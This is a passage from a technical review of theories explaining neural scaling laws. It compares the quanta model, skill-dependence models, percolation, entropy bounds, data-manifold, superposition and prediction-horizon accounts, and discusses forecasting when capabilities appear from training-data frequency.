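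The researchers call the composite task contrived. Parity is an extreme case because knowing only some of the inputs doesn't help predict the output. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* instead uses NAND, which outputs 0 only if both inputs are 1. If one input is 0, the output is 1 regardless of the other, so learning either input lowers the loss from 0.81 to 0.5 bits. In one run, the loss on such a task fell to about 0.5 bits when the network learned one input, stayed there for more than 10,000 steps, and dropped to zero when the network learned the other. Text probably contains both kinds of combination, but a network has to learn the parts elsewhere only if learning one part alone doesn't lower the loss.

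### Independent skills that take turns

A network can also learn two skills in sequence because they compete. *Physics of Skill Learning* describes a network trained with Adam on two unrelated parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The network made rapid progress on the rarer task only after finishing the common one, and took roughly twice as long to learn it, rather than ten times as long. The researchers call this the domino effect and explain it with three models, each simpler than the last.

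In the geometry model, each skill is a direction in the space of weights, and the level of the skill is how far training has moved the weights in that direction. Under plain gradient descent, unrelated skills don't interfere, and learning time is proportional to 1/p_k. Under sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount, the common skill determines the direction of nearly all the changes until the network has learned it. After that, the network takes full-size steps toward the rare skill, so learning it takes about as long as learning the common one did. Adam falls between the two.

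The resource model drops the directions and lets skills compete for a limited amount of learning. If u_i is the part of skill i that the network has not yet learned, then

du_i/dt = −η·p_i·u_i / (Σ_j p_j·u_j + N_0)

where η is an effective learning rate and N_0 represents learning that goes to waste, for example because of noise. As the network masters a common skill, that skill's share of the learning passes to the others. The domino model goes further and assumes that the network learns skills strictly one at a time, each in the same number of steps. The number of skills is then proportional to S, so

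α_S = α

instead of α/(1+α). This makes the step and parameter exponents equal, which is closer to the re-estimated Chinchilla exponents than the quanta model's prediction is.

The derivation of the domino model assumes that each skill is far more common than the next, which is false in a long tail. With α = 0.083, the 101st skill is 99 percent as common as the 100th. But the resource model gives the same exponent without that assumption. Its solution is u_i = e^(−c·p_i), where c grows during training. This is also the chance that Hutter's learner has not yet seen a feature, with c in place of D, so the excess loss falls as c^(−α/(1+α)). The number of steps it takes to reach a given c is proportional to

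Σ_i (1 − e^(−c·p_i)) + N_0·c

The sum is roughly the number of skills learned, and grows as c^(1/(1+α)). While the sum dominates, the loss falls as S^(−α). But the waste term grows faster, and once it dominates, c is proportional to S and the exponent drops to α/(1+α), as in the quanta model. Real networks seem to fall between these two cases. In the parity experiments with the best-performing Adam settings, the step exponents tended to lie between α/(1+α) and α.

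The resource model can also represent dependence between skills, through a factor that holds back a skill until the network has learned its prerequisites. In one simulated chain of three skills, the most common skill was learned last because it depended on the second most common, which depended on the rarest. This is a small version of the invoice problem, except that here the researchers specified the dependence by hand.

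### The order of learning in language models

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* proposes that language models learn a skill after the skills it depends on, and that the order is much the same in different models. It calls this the implicit curriculum hypothesis. The tests include 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, putting a verb into its "-ing" form or translating a word. Another 38 composite tasks combine such steps, for example turning "run" into "RUNNING".

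The researchers tested ten open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, from the Pythia, OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and LLM360 families. They used about 20 checkpoints per model, all from within the first trillion tokens of training, and counted a task as learned when accuracy first passed 80 percent. The rank correlation between the orders in which two models learned the tasks averaged 0.81 over the 45 pairs and was never below 0.64. The models learned copying early, then changes of case, word forms, translation and, much later, multi-step reasoning.

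The quanta sequence would predict a shared order, but the study did not measure how often the training text uses each skill. Models trained on similar text would also share an order if frequency alone determined it. The agreement was weaker, with an average correlation of about 0.5, when the researchers counted a task as learned once a model reached a fixed fraction of its own best accuracy. They suspect that a weak model can meet this lower threshold without being able to do the task.

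In 54 of 76 cases, a composite task emerged no earlier than its components; in 19 it came before one component, and in 3 before both. This is weaker evidence for dependence than it looks, because composite tasks would tend to reach the threshold later even if learning one skill did nothing for another. For example, a model that gets the "-ing" form right 90 percent of the time and capital letters right 90 percent of the time would get both right only 81 percent of the time if the errors were independent. Ties also count as support for the hypothesis, and they are more likely because the checkpoints are about 20 billion tokens apart.

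The researchers then predicted how accuracy on 26 composite tasks changed during training, using the learning curves of other tasks that produced similar internal activations in the model. The average R² was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. When they used only simple tasks, the average error in predicted accuracy rose by 13.5 percentage points. Composite tasks evidently share something that their parts lack, and the ability to chain steps may be a skill of its own. The activations came from prompts that the model had answered correctly, so the method explains past learning better than it forecasts new abilities.

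### Zipf's law inside a hierarchy

Cagnetta and colleagues studied dependence between skills mathematically, using data from a random grammar. A label at the top produces a group of s symbols, each of which produces another s symbols, and so on for L levels. The bottom row is the input. Each level has v possible symbols, and each symbol has m rules for what it can produce. In one level, the rules follow a Zipf distribution, and f_k is the probability that a symbol uses its k-th most common rule.

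One task is to work out the label from the bottom row. A network can learn a rule once the rule's correlation with the label stands out from sampling noise, which takes about v·m^(L−1)/f_k samples. The factor v·m^(L−1) has the same role as the threshold τ in the quanta model. With 25 symbols and 25 rules per symbol, it is 625 for two levels and 15,625 for three. The network must also interpret all s^(L−1) groups in the input correctly, so for large D the error is roughly

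s^(L−1) · (D / (v·m^(L−1)))^(−α/(1+α))

The power law has the same exponent as in Hutter's model, even though these networks generalise to inputs they have never seen. The hierarchy makes the constant larger and delays the start of the power law. Experiments with convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, closely matched the predicted curves.

The result is different when a network has to predict the last symbol from the ones before it, as a language model does. It first memorises which symbols follow their immediate neighbours, and at this stage its loss again approaches a plateau with Hutter's exponent. After that, it improves by using longer stretches of context, one level of the hierarchy at a time. Each further level takes m² times as much data and multiplies the excess loss by m/v^(s−1), so

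α_D = log(v^(s−1)/m) / (2·log m)

For groups of two, with 32 symbols and 8 rules per symbol, each level takes 64 times as much data as the one before and cuts the excess loss to a quarter, which gives an exponent of 1/3. This exponent does not depend on the Zipf parameter α. Transformers trained on such data had the same overall slope whether the rules were equally common or very unequal. The rule frequencies affected only the loss floor and the details of the curve.

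This is the most serious challenge that dependence poses to the quanta model, because it removes the link between α and the data exponent in the task that language models perform. But eight rules make a short tail. With α = 1, the rarest rule needs 64 times as much data as the most common one, an increase no larger than the one from adding a level. An infinitely long tail of rules might still determine the slope. Real sentences also vary in structure much more than this grammar allows, and Cagnetta, Raventós and co-authors later worked from the measured statistics of real text.

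### Text that needs several skills at once

A sentence can require several skills even if none is a prerequisite for another. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, use an example by the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". To tell whom "they" refers to, a reader needs grammar, a sense of cause and effect, and some knowledge of demonstrations. Arora and Goyal assume that each passage needs k skills drawn at random, and that a model's mistakes on comprehension questions track its excess loss.

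Suppose a model fails on 5 percent of passages, each of which needs k random skills. If we join the passages in pairs and count a pair as failed when either passage fails, at most 10 percent of pairs fail. Each pair needs 2k random skills, which form k random pairs of skills. Halving the model's excess loss brings the limit on failures back to 5 percent, so Arora and Goyal's guarantee for pairs of skills is then as good as the original model's guarantee for single skills. With the original Chinchilla exponents, this takes about ten times the parameters and data, and another tenfold increase in both extends the guarantee to groups of four skills.

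Their argument derives the skills from the scaling law, the reverse of the quanta model. Their argument also implies that models can handle combinations they have never seen. With 10,000 skills there are about 10^32 ways to fill eight places, far more than any training set could cover. The factor of ten is less certain because it depends on the fitted exponent. With the Pythia exponent of 0.083, it would be about 4,200.

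*Skill-Mix* points out that the theory never has to specify what combining skills means. This keeps the theory general, but it leaves out the fact that networks can fail to learn a combination even when they train on every part, as 13 of 40 did in the composite parity task. The random draw also rules out any systematic link between skills, and Arora and Goyal leave hierarchical structure to future work.

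### Revising the quanta model

The central sum of the quanta model doesn't require skills to be independent. If each prediction needs one final skill, the excess loss is still proportional to the share of predictions whose final skill the network hasn't learned, whatever order it learns in. But if skills depend on one another, the model's learning order has to change, and so does its assumption that every skill takes the same resources to learn.

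*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* proposes instead that a skill's learning time is proportional to κ/p, where p is how often the skill is used and κ is its conditional complexity, meaning how hard it is to learn given the skills the network has already learned. For example, x^8 would be hard for a network to learn directly but much easier once it can square a number, because it then only has to square three times. Learning one skill can therefore cause another to be learned earlier without any change in frequency.

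In a hierarchy of 60 parity-based tasks, frequency still had the largest effect on learning time, which scaled as frequency to the power −0.98. Each level of depth added only about 14 percent. In a smaller hierarchy, the researchers varied how often composite tasks appeared relative to their components. When the frequencies were nearly equal, the networks learned the component first in all 96 cases. When the composite tasks were five times as common, the networks learned them first in 73 of the 96 cases, apparently by a direct route. The networks therefore didn't have to learn the component before the composite task, and frequency helped determine whether they used the component at all.

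If rarer skills are also harder, so that the k-th needs a number of examples proportional to k^δ, the data exponent becomes

α_D = α/(1+α+δ)

With α = 0.083, a δ of 0.5 lowers the data exponent α_D from 0.077 to 0.052. If every skill still needs the same number of parameters, a positive δ makes α_D fall further below the parameter exponent α_N, so it can't explain why α_D is larger than α_N in some language-model fits, such as the re-estimated Chinchilla one. Competition between skills, as in the resource model, at least moves the step exponent in the right direction.

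A hierarchy of skills might explain where the Zipf distribution comes from. If every skill branches into two more specialised ones, each used 2.12 times less often, the number of skills doubles at each level while their frequency falls by slightly more than half. This gives a power law with α = log(2.12)/log(2) − 1, or about 0.083. The two specialised skills then account for 94 percent of the uses of the skill above them, and only 6 percent of its uses stand alone. With a heavier tail, fewer examples teach a prerequisite by itself.

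## Other accounts of where the power law comes from

A hierarchy of branching skills could produce a long tail, but only if the skills' frequency of use falls by the right factor at each level. Hutter assumes the long tail, as do Michaud and colleagues. Two later papers connect it to more basic properties of data. Other researchers obtain power-law loss curves without a list of separate skills, and some do so without a power law in the data.

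### Clusters at a percolation threshold

Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, tries to derive the tail from percolation theory, which studies how random links join points into clusters. Each point on a high-dimensional grid is a possible input, and Brill links two neighbouring inputs if the same function gives the right output for both. Each cluster is one subtask, such as writing Python or choosing chess moves. Brill treats the links as random because the way inputs are encoded has no particular connection to the structure of the tasks.

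The result depends on the share of neighbouring pairs that are linked. Above a critical share, one giant cluster dominates, and learning means approximating a single function. At the critical share, the number of clusters of size s falls as s^(−5/2) if the grid has at least six dimensions. Brill concludes that the k-th largest cluster has size proportional to k^(−2), which is a Zipf distribution with α = 1.

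That conclusion rests on a questionable step. Brill takes a cluster's rank to be proportional to the share of points in clusters at least as large, which falls with cluster size s as s^(−1/2). But the rank is the number of such clusters, which falls as s^(−3/2). Sizes then fall with rank k only as k^(−2/3), which is too slow to give any α above zero. Brill's formula does hold for a dataset built by picking random points and including the whole cluster around each, because larger clusters are then more likely to be included. Brill's simulations work this way, but it is unclear why real datasets would.

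With α = 1, the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.5. The predicted parameter exponent is 1 if every parameter adds an independent degree of freedom, or 0.39 if only the network's width does. The re-estimated Chinchilla exponents are 0.366 for data and 0.348 for parameters, so Brill suggests that language models could still use data more efficiently. The predicted curves matched simulations well, but Brill did not test neural networks. The simulations used a nearest-neighbour method that was given each point's cluster.

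The theory also doesn't require data to be at the critical share. Brill argues that people choose datasets that are worth learning. Far below the critical share, data resemble noise, and far above it, the single function depends on too many inputs to be learned efficiently.

### From Zipf's law to entropy

Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, starts from Zipf's law and works out what it implies for any learner. The argument has three steps:

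1. If word frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, the number of different words in a text of t tokens grows as t^(1/(1+α)). This is Heaps' law.
2. Suppose each new item carries some minimum amount of information that earlier items do not reveal. The entropy of the text then exceeds its long-run rate times t by an amount that grows at least as fast as t^(1/(1+α)). Hilberg's hypothesis is that the entropy of real text has an extra part of this form.
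3. The growth of that extra entropy per token shows how much is still unpredictable after D tokens. It is at least proportional to D^(−α/(1+α)), so no learner's excess loss can fall faster.

The quanta model's exponents, α/(1+α) for data and α for parameters, therefore become upper limits. Dębowski proves the second step for an artificial source that he calls a Santa Fe process. Hutter's pairs of features and fixed labels are a special case of this process, and Dębowski describes them as a later rediscovery.

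Takahira and co-authors used a compression program to estimate that the extra entropy of real text grows as about t^0.8. This would limit the data exponent to at most 0.2 and the parameter exponent to at most 0.25. The exponents of Kaplan and colleagues are below these limits, but the re-estimated Chinchilla exponents are above them. The conflict may come from the compression program, which also has to learn the text. If it learns slowly, it overestimates how fast the extra entropy grows, which makes the limits too low. The limits are also higher if words cluster in particular passages, as they do in real text.

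Dębowski's argument does not explain Zipf's law itself. He lists several candidate explanations, from random typing to processes in which common words become even more common, and says that no single explanation exists.

### Smooth functions on a data surface

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, replace the list of skills with a smooth surface. They suppose that a network reduces each input to the d numbers that matter for its task, so each input becomes a point on a d-dimensional surface, or manifold. The network learns by approximating a smooth function on this surface, and with more parameters it can divide the surface into smaller pieces.

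Suppose the surface is a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, cut into small cubes with sides of length s. This takes N = s^(−d) small cubes. If the network gives a single value to each small cube, its error is proportional to s and its squared error to s². If it fits a linear function in each small cube, the error is proportional to s² and the squared error to s⁴. Since s = N^(−1/d), the second case gives

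L − L_inf ∝ N^(−4/d)

Many networks compute functions made of linear pieces, so Sharma and Kaplan expect an exponent of 4/d. The same exponent applies to cross-entropy, which behaves like squared error when the errors are small.

With d = 4, halving the side of the small cubes takes 16 times as many parameters and cuts the excess loss to a sixteenth. A parameter exponent of 0.076 requires d to be about 53, and halving the side then takes 2^53, or about 9 quadrillion, times as many parameters for the same reduction in loss. This could explain why the power law continues over so many orders of magnitude, since even an enormous increase in the number of parameters makes the cubes only a little smaller.

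Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula by training networks to imitate other networks with a known number of inputs, and the exponents closely matched 4/d. For GPT-type language models, they estimated d from the distances between neighbouring activations and found a dimension of at least 90, not the 53 that the formula requires. The theory allows this, because a function that is simpler than a typical one can have an exponent above 4/d. But the formula then gives only a lower limit on the exponent, which here is 0.044 or less. The re-estimated Chinchilla exponent would require a dimension of only 11 or 12, which is much further from the measured dimension.

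Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, apply the surface argument to both data and model size. They call this resolution-limited scaling and distinguish it from variance-limited scaling, in which a network approaches the loss it would have with infinite width or infinite data. Variance-limited scaling has an exponent of 1 and needs no special structure in the data. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) points out that both can occur together. The loss then follows the resolution-limited law as the scarce resource grows and the variance-limited law as the plentiful one grows.

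This gives a way to tell which resource is scarce. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports an exponent of about 1 for model size and 0.54 for data, and concludes that data are the main constraint. In the surface theory, 0.54 implies a dimension of at least 7.4. Language-model exponents are well below 1 for both resources, so variance-limited scaling cannot explain them.

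### Linear models with a long-tailed spectrum

For very wide networks, Bahri and colleagues also derive resolution-limited scaling from a spectrum. In a linear model, the spectrum lists how much the data vary along each independent direction, in decreasing order. In 2022, Maloney, Roberts and Sully solved a model in which this spectrum follows a power law and the learner uses N random combinations of the underlying features.

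Suppose the k-th direction has a strength proportional to k^(−(α+1)), and the learner captures roughly the N strongest directions. The error is then proportional to N^(−α), by the same sum as in the quanta model. However, the learner can capture part of a direction, whereas in the quanta model a network either has a skill or lacks it. A typical input also varies along all the directions at once.

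Without noise, D examples give D equations, enough to determine about D directions, so the data exponent is also α. In Hutter's model, most examples instead repeat features the learner already knows, which lowers the exponent to α/(1+α).

Linear models are easier to analyse than transformers, but their features are fixed before training. Cagnetta and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper on natural language that this limits what we can infer from linear models about language models, which learn their features.

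### Features that share directions

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, attribute the parameter exponent to the network's limited width. A network of width m represents each token as a vector of m numbers. At most m features can have mutually perpendicular directions, so a network with more features must either leave some out or let features overlap. This overlap is called superposition.

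Liu and colleagues trained a small network to compress a list of features into m numbers and then reconstruct the list. They used weight decay to control how many features the network kept. When it kept only the most common ones, the loss came from the features it ignored. In that case, if the feature frequencies followed Zipf's law, the loss fell as a power law in the width m with exponent α. The quanta model gives the same exponent if capacity is proportional to width. Other frequency distributions gave no clear power law.

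When the network kept nearly all features, the loss came from their overlap. If many directions are spread out evenly in m dimensions, the squared overlap between two of them is about 1/m, so doubling the width m halves the loss. The loss scaled this way whether the feature frequencies fell linearly, exponentially or as a power law. The exponent rose above 1 only for Zipf distributions with α greater than about 1/2, where it was roughly 2α.

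Language models seem to be in the second situation. Liu and colleagues examined four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The squared overlaps between the vectors for output tokens fell roughly as 1/m, and the part of the loss that depended on model size fell as m^(−0.91). In the Chinchilla models, parameter count grew as m^2.52, so a loss proportional to 1/m implies a parameter exponent of about 0.40, slightly above the re-estimated exponent.

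This is good evidence that features overlap, but weaker evidence that overlap determines the exponent. The wider models also had more layers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of width. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the loss depends on depth.

Liu and Gore later argued that layers partly average out one another's errors, so one part of the loss is inversely proportional to depth. The number of parameters, N, is roughly proportional to width² × depth. In the best-shaped network, width and depth both grow as N^(1/3), so the parameter exponent is 1/3.

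Liu and Gore also predict an exponent of 1/3 for training time. It arises when a network learns to make confident predictions using softmax, the function that turns its output scores into probabilities. If every training step uses new text, the data exponent is also 1/3. In this theory, the frequencies of words or skills affect only the constants of the scaling law.

Both predictions are close to the re-estimated Chinchilla exponents. On four Pythia models, Liu and Gore found time exponents between 0.31 and 0.37, whereas Michaud and colleagues had reported step exponents of 0.037 to 0.06 for smaller Pythia models. Liu and Gore fitted a separate final loss for each model and measured time as the sum of the learning rates. Whether the Pythia models seem to support this theory depends partly on how one fits the curve.

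### Power laws without a long tail in the data

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, tested whether networks can produce power-law loss curves from data that contain no power law. They made a random graph with about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 links, and trained a transformer to predict the next node in random walks on it. Each step of a walk moved to any of the current node's neighbours with equal probability. All nodes had similar numbers of links, so none appeared much more often in the walks than the others.

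The loss still fell roughly as a power law in both parameters and data. An exponential fit had about 7 times the squared error of a power-law fit for parameters and 24 times for data. Barkeshli and colleagues then trained two-layer transformers on increasingly realistic text. In one dataset, each token depended only on the one before, with the same probabilities as in web text. Other datasets were generated by small transformers trained on web text.

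| Training data | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks on a graph | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text based on pairs of tokens | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The power law in data for random walks is not very surprising. Because the next node is random, even a simple count of past moves has an excess loss that falls as 1/D, as in Hutter's model with noisy labels and finitely many features. The transformers learned more slowly than simple counting, with an exponent of 0.75.

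The parameter result is harder to explain with quanta. If each link were an equally common quantum, the loss should fall linearly with the number of links learned. A power law in model size therefore doesn't require a long tail, at least over the range in this experiment. A long tail could still help explain why the exponents are smaller for real text.

Barkeshli and colleagues caution that their fitted exponents depend on the range of the fit. They also refitted the data from the six Pythia models for which Michaud and colleagues had obtained an exponent of 0.083. Adding a loss floor nearly doubled the exponent and cut the squared error almost tenfold. If α_N = α, the tail for these models would be considerably lighter than Michaud and colleagues inferred.

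### Predicting the data exponent from text

Cagnetta and colleagues derive the data exponent from how much a model's predictions improve as it uses more of the preceding text. A nearby word is usually more useful for predicting the next word than one from several sentences earlier. The distant word's influence is also harder to detect, so a model needs more data to learn to use it. As the training set grows, the model can use longer context.

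The theory needs two measured properties of the text. One is how quickly additional context makes the next token more predictable. Let H_n be the entropy of the next token when the n tokens before it are known. This is the lowest average loss that any model could reach with that much context. As n grows, H_n approaches a limit H_∞, and the theory assumes

H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

The other property is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance. For every pair of tokens, one can compare how often the second appears n places after the first with how often it would do so by chance. The differences form a large table, C(n). Its strength ‖C(n)‖ is its largest singular value, which measures the strongest pattern in the table. The theory assumes

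‖C(n)‖ ∝ n^(−β)

(These exponents are unrelated to the γ and β of Zou and colleagues.)

With D training tokens, random sampling gives the entries of the table an error of about D^(−1/2). A link at distance n is detectable only if n^(−β) is larger than this error, up to a constant, which requires D to be larger than about n^(2β). The greatest useful distance, which Cagnetta and colleagues call the prediction horizon, is therefore

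n*(D) ∝ D^(1/(2β))

If the model makes good use of everything within the horizon and nothing beyond it, its loss is about H_n at n = n*. Substituting the horizon into the formula for H_n gives

L − H_∞ ∝ D^(−γ/(2β)), and α_D = γ/(2β)

For example, with β = 0.88, a model needs 3.4 times as much text to double its horizon. Doubling the horizon lowers the excess loss by about 20 percent when γ = 0.325.

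Cagnetta and colleagues tested the prediction on TinyStories and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured β by counting pairs of tokens. They estimated γ from the losses of trained models at different context lengths, because there are too many possible contexts to count. Several types of model gave similar entropy curves, so γ seems to be a property of the text rather than of one architecture.

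They then trained GPT-2-style transformers on different amounts of text, with enough parameters that model size did not limit the loss. The observed ranges below are 95 percent confidence intervals for the slope of the learning curve. The shorter fit uses the five smallest training sets.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
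| Predicted α_D | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Observed α_D, five points | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Observed α_D, longest fit | 0.149 to 0.175 (12 points) | 0.147 to 0.161 (8 points) |

The agreement is impressive because nobody adjusted γ or β to match the learning curves. The theory also correctly predicts that the loss falls faster on TinyStories. On that corpus, however, the observed exponent decreases as the fit includes larger training sets, and the estimate from the longest fit barely overlaps the predicted range. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the formula to fail once the horizon approaches the model's maximum context length.

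A second test uses the separate learning curves for predictions with different amounts of context. According to the theory, dividing D by n^(2β) and multiplying the loss by n^γ should give these curves the same shape. The rescaled curves nearly coincided for both collections. For TinyStories, the match became visibly worse when β was outside its measured range. One exception was a LLaMA-style model, whose curves matched best with a β of 0.6 to 0.7, although its overall loss still fell at about the predicted rate.

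The formula also requires errors within the horizon to shrink quickly. If they shrink only as D^(−δ), the data exponent is the smaller of δ and γ/(2β). Cagnetta and colleagues found that the errors shrank fast enough in every case they checked on TinyStories, with contexts of up to 12 tokens. They expect shallow networks and linear models to fail this condition. On artificial hierarchical data, convolutional networks can learn faster than the horizon argument allows. The statistics of the text therefore predict the exponent only for a suitable class of networks.

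The fitted exponents are somewhat uncertain. The formula describes excess loss, but the published fits use the total loss without subtracting a floor. The same floor flattens both the curve that gives γ and the learning curve, so their agreement can still support the horizon mechanism. But subtracting the floor might make both exponents larger, which would matter for extrapolation. The estimate of γ for WikiText also relies on only three context lengths.

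The test was also limited in range. The horizon reached only a few tens of tokens, while current models train on trillions of tokens and can read more than 100,000 at once. On WikiText, the links between tokens weaken at a different rate once the tokens are more than about 32 apart, so the exponent may change with more data.

The predicted exponent is below γ whenever β > 1/2, as it is for both collections. This is consistent with Dębowski's limit, which in this notation is α_D ≤ γ. Like the quanta model, the theory derives one power law from others that it does not explain, but it starts from properties of text that researchers can measure without first identifying a model's skills.

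### Telling the accounts apart

| Account | Parameter exponent | Data exponent | Main source of the exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quanta model | α | α/(1+α) | how often skills are used |
| Smooth surface | at least 4/d | at least 4/d | dimension of the data |
| Linear model | α | α | spectrum of the data |
| Superposition | about 0.40 for Chinchilla's model shapes | no prediction | overlap of features |
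| Liu and Gore | 1/3 | 1/3 | network architecture and softmax |
| Prediction horizon | no prediction | γ/(2β) | value and strength of distant context |

The data and parameter exponents alone can't show which account is right, because most accounts have an adjustable quantity and the measured values depend on the loss floor. Changing the data while keeping the network the same is more informative. Liu and Gore predict that the exponents stay at 1/3, while the quanta and horizon theories allow them to change. In experiments by Barkeshli and colleagues, the parameter exponent fell from 0.98 on the simplest text to 0.50 on real web text. This counts against fixed exponents, though the networks had only two layers.

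Liu and Gore suggest that different theories may apply at different stages of training. Early on, a model's predictions are spread over many tokens, and the exponent could depend on the text, as Cagnetta and colleagues found. Later, the predictions become more confident and the exponent could approach 1/3. Training on much more text of the same kind would test this. If they are right, the slopes for TinyStories and WikiText should both become steeper and end up about equal.

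Researchers would have to vary frequency and distance independently to distinguish the quanta model from the horizon theory. They could add a long tail of rare facts, each stated within a single sentence, while keeping γ and β nearly the same. This should change the data exponent under the quanta model but not under the horizon theory. Earlier results on next-token prediction in an artificial grammar favour the horizon theory, but only for a short list of rules.

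Superposition requires a different test, in which researchers vary the network's width m and keep the number of layers fixed. If overlap between features determines the loss, the loss should fall as 1/m even when the frequencies of words or skills change. If the network instead does not represent rare features, the exponent should depend on how often features occur.

Some of these explanations could be true together. For example, overlap might determine how loss falls with model size, while a long tail determines how it falls with data. The quanta model's data exponent would then still hold, but its assumption that α_N equals α would not. Brill's theory combines separate subtasks with a smooth function inside each one, so a network could learn new subtasks while improving on those it has already learned.

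Frequency and distance may also be related in real text. Long patterns tend to be rarer than short ones, and Wang and colleagues found that models learn tokens later when predicting them takes more context. The quanta model can reproduce the predicted data exponents for TinyStories and WikiText with α set to 0.23 and 0.16 respectively. It then predicts parameter exponents equal to these α values, which researchers could check by training smaller networks on plentiful text of each kind.

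## Forecasting when a capability will appear

The rival accounts mostly predict how the average loss falls. The quanta model also gives each skill its own frequency, so it should allow a forecast of when a network will learn a particular skill. Michaud and colleagues suggest in one sentence that one could forecast a capability by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. They do not work out a method, but their formulas for data and parameters are enough to build one.

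### From frequency to data and parameters

1. Estimate p, the share of tokens in the training text that the skill would help to predict.
2. Divide the threshold τ by p. A network needs about τ/p tokens of distinct text to see τ relevant examples.
3. Find the skill's rank from the Zipf formula, k ≈ (p·ζ(α+1))^(−1/(1+α)), and multiply it by c, the number of parameters per quantum. A network with c·k parameters has room for this skill and all the more common ones.

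The table uses α = 0.083 and two invented values, τ = 1,000 and c = 1,000.

| | Helps on one token in a million | Helps on one token in ten million |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens needed | 1 billion | 10 billion |
| Rank in the quanta sequence | about 33,000 | about 280,000 |
| Parameters needed | about 33 million | about 280 million |

A skill that is ten times rarer needs ten times as much data and about 8.4 times as many parameters. If α were 0.35, close to the re-estimated Chinchilla exponent for parameters, it would need 5.5 times as many parameters.

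These ratios do not depend on τ or c. A forecaster could start from a skill that appeared at a known scale, compare its frequency with that of the new skill, and multiply the known scale by the corresponding ratio, much as Nam and colleagues did with parity tasks. This works only if both skills have the same τ and c.

### What a forecaster would have to know

Nobody has reliable general values of τ or c for language models, and the frequency p is often harder to find. For a fact, one can count the documents that mention both its halves, such as "Dante" and "Florence". Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) did this for trivia questions in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* and checked 300 of the matching documents by hand. Only 33 percent contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 percent contained something relevant.

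Searching for a pair of words can't measure how often text requires a skill such as spotting a flawed argument. Gradient clustering can't measure this frequency for a skill that no model has yet, because it finds only mechanisms that a model already uses.

Many developers also keep their training text secret. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tried to infer training-data frequencies from a model's internal representations. They fitted their method on one open model and applied it to another, GPT-J. In 65 percent of cases, the method estimated how often a term occurred in GPT-J's training text to within a factor of ten. Estimates for pairs of terms, which matter more for facts, were not consistently better than predicting the average.

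### Gradual and sudden benchmark scores

A forecaster also has to know which quanta a benchmark needs. Srivastava and co-authors found that scores on some benchmark tasks rise steadily with model size, while others jump. In the quantization model, whether scores rise steadily or jump depends on how far apart the relevant quanta are in the quanta sequence.

Suppose a benchmark has ten kinds of question, each needing a different skill. If the rarest skill is 1,000 times rarer than the most common one, the score rises in steps as the data grows 1,000-fold, or as the number of parameters grows 590-fold for α = 0.083. If the ten frequencies are within a factor of two of each other, the score rises from zero to full marks within one doubling of the data.

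If every question instead needs all ten skills, the score stays at zero until the network learns the rarest one, no matter how common the others are. A forecaster who identified nine skills but missed a tenth that was 100 times rarer than the rest would underestimate the data needed by a factor of 100.

### Recall of common and rare facts

The closest empirical tests concern facts, because researchers can count how often a fact appears in training data. Kandpal and colleagues tested BLOOM, an open family of language models, without giving it documents to consult. The largest version, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 percent of questions correctly when about 10 training documents were relevant, and more than 55 percent when about 10,000 were. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so the rare questions were probably not inherently harder.

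To test whether frequency caused the difference, they trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, once on a full collection of web pages and once without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Removing those documents sharply reduced accuracy on the questions that had many relevant documents in the full collection.

Accuracy rises with frequency much more gradually than it would with a single fixed threshold. This may be partly because the counts are rough and the questions vary in difficulty. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) controlled the training better by training eight models themselves on the same five billion tokens of Wikipedia. They counted sentences that mention both halves of a fact and fitted a smooth curve to the chance of recalling it. For the best model, the curve gives an accuracy of 34 percent after 10 mentions and 62 percent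 after 1,000.

Christoph and colleagues preferred a smooth curve to a step because a model can guess a fact from related ones, or learn it and later forget it. The larger models, with around 400 million parameters, did better than smaller ones of the same design on facts with fewer than 1,024 mentions, but had no consistent advantage on more common facts. This fits the quantization model, in which larger networks learn more of the rare items in the tail.

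Newer and much larger models show the same pattern. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and scored whether the references were real, accurate and relevant. They fitted the scores of 16 of these models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, to an S-shaped curve:

quality = σ(1.48·log₁₀ N + 0.46·log₁₀ W − 5.19)

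Here N is the number of parameters in billions and W is the number of scholarly works on the topic. The formula explained 60 percent of the variation. Larger models also tended to recall less-cited references correctly. The median citation count of correctly recalled references was 2,419 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter one.

According to the formula, a model needs only about twice as many parameters to reach the same quality on a topic with a tenth as many works, while the quanta model gives a factor of 8.4. These results don't necessarily contradict each other, because a topic with ten times as many works also has more separate facts, so each fact need not be ten times as common.

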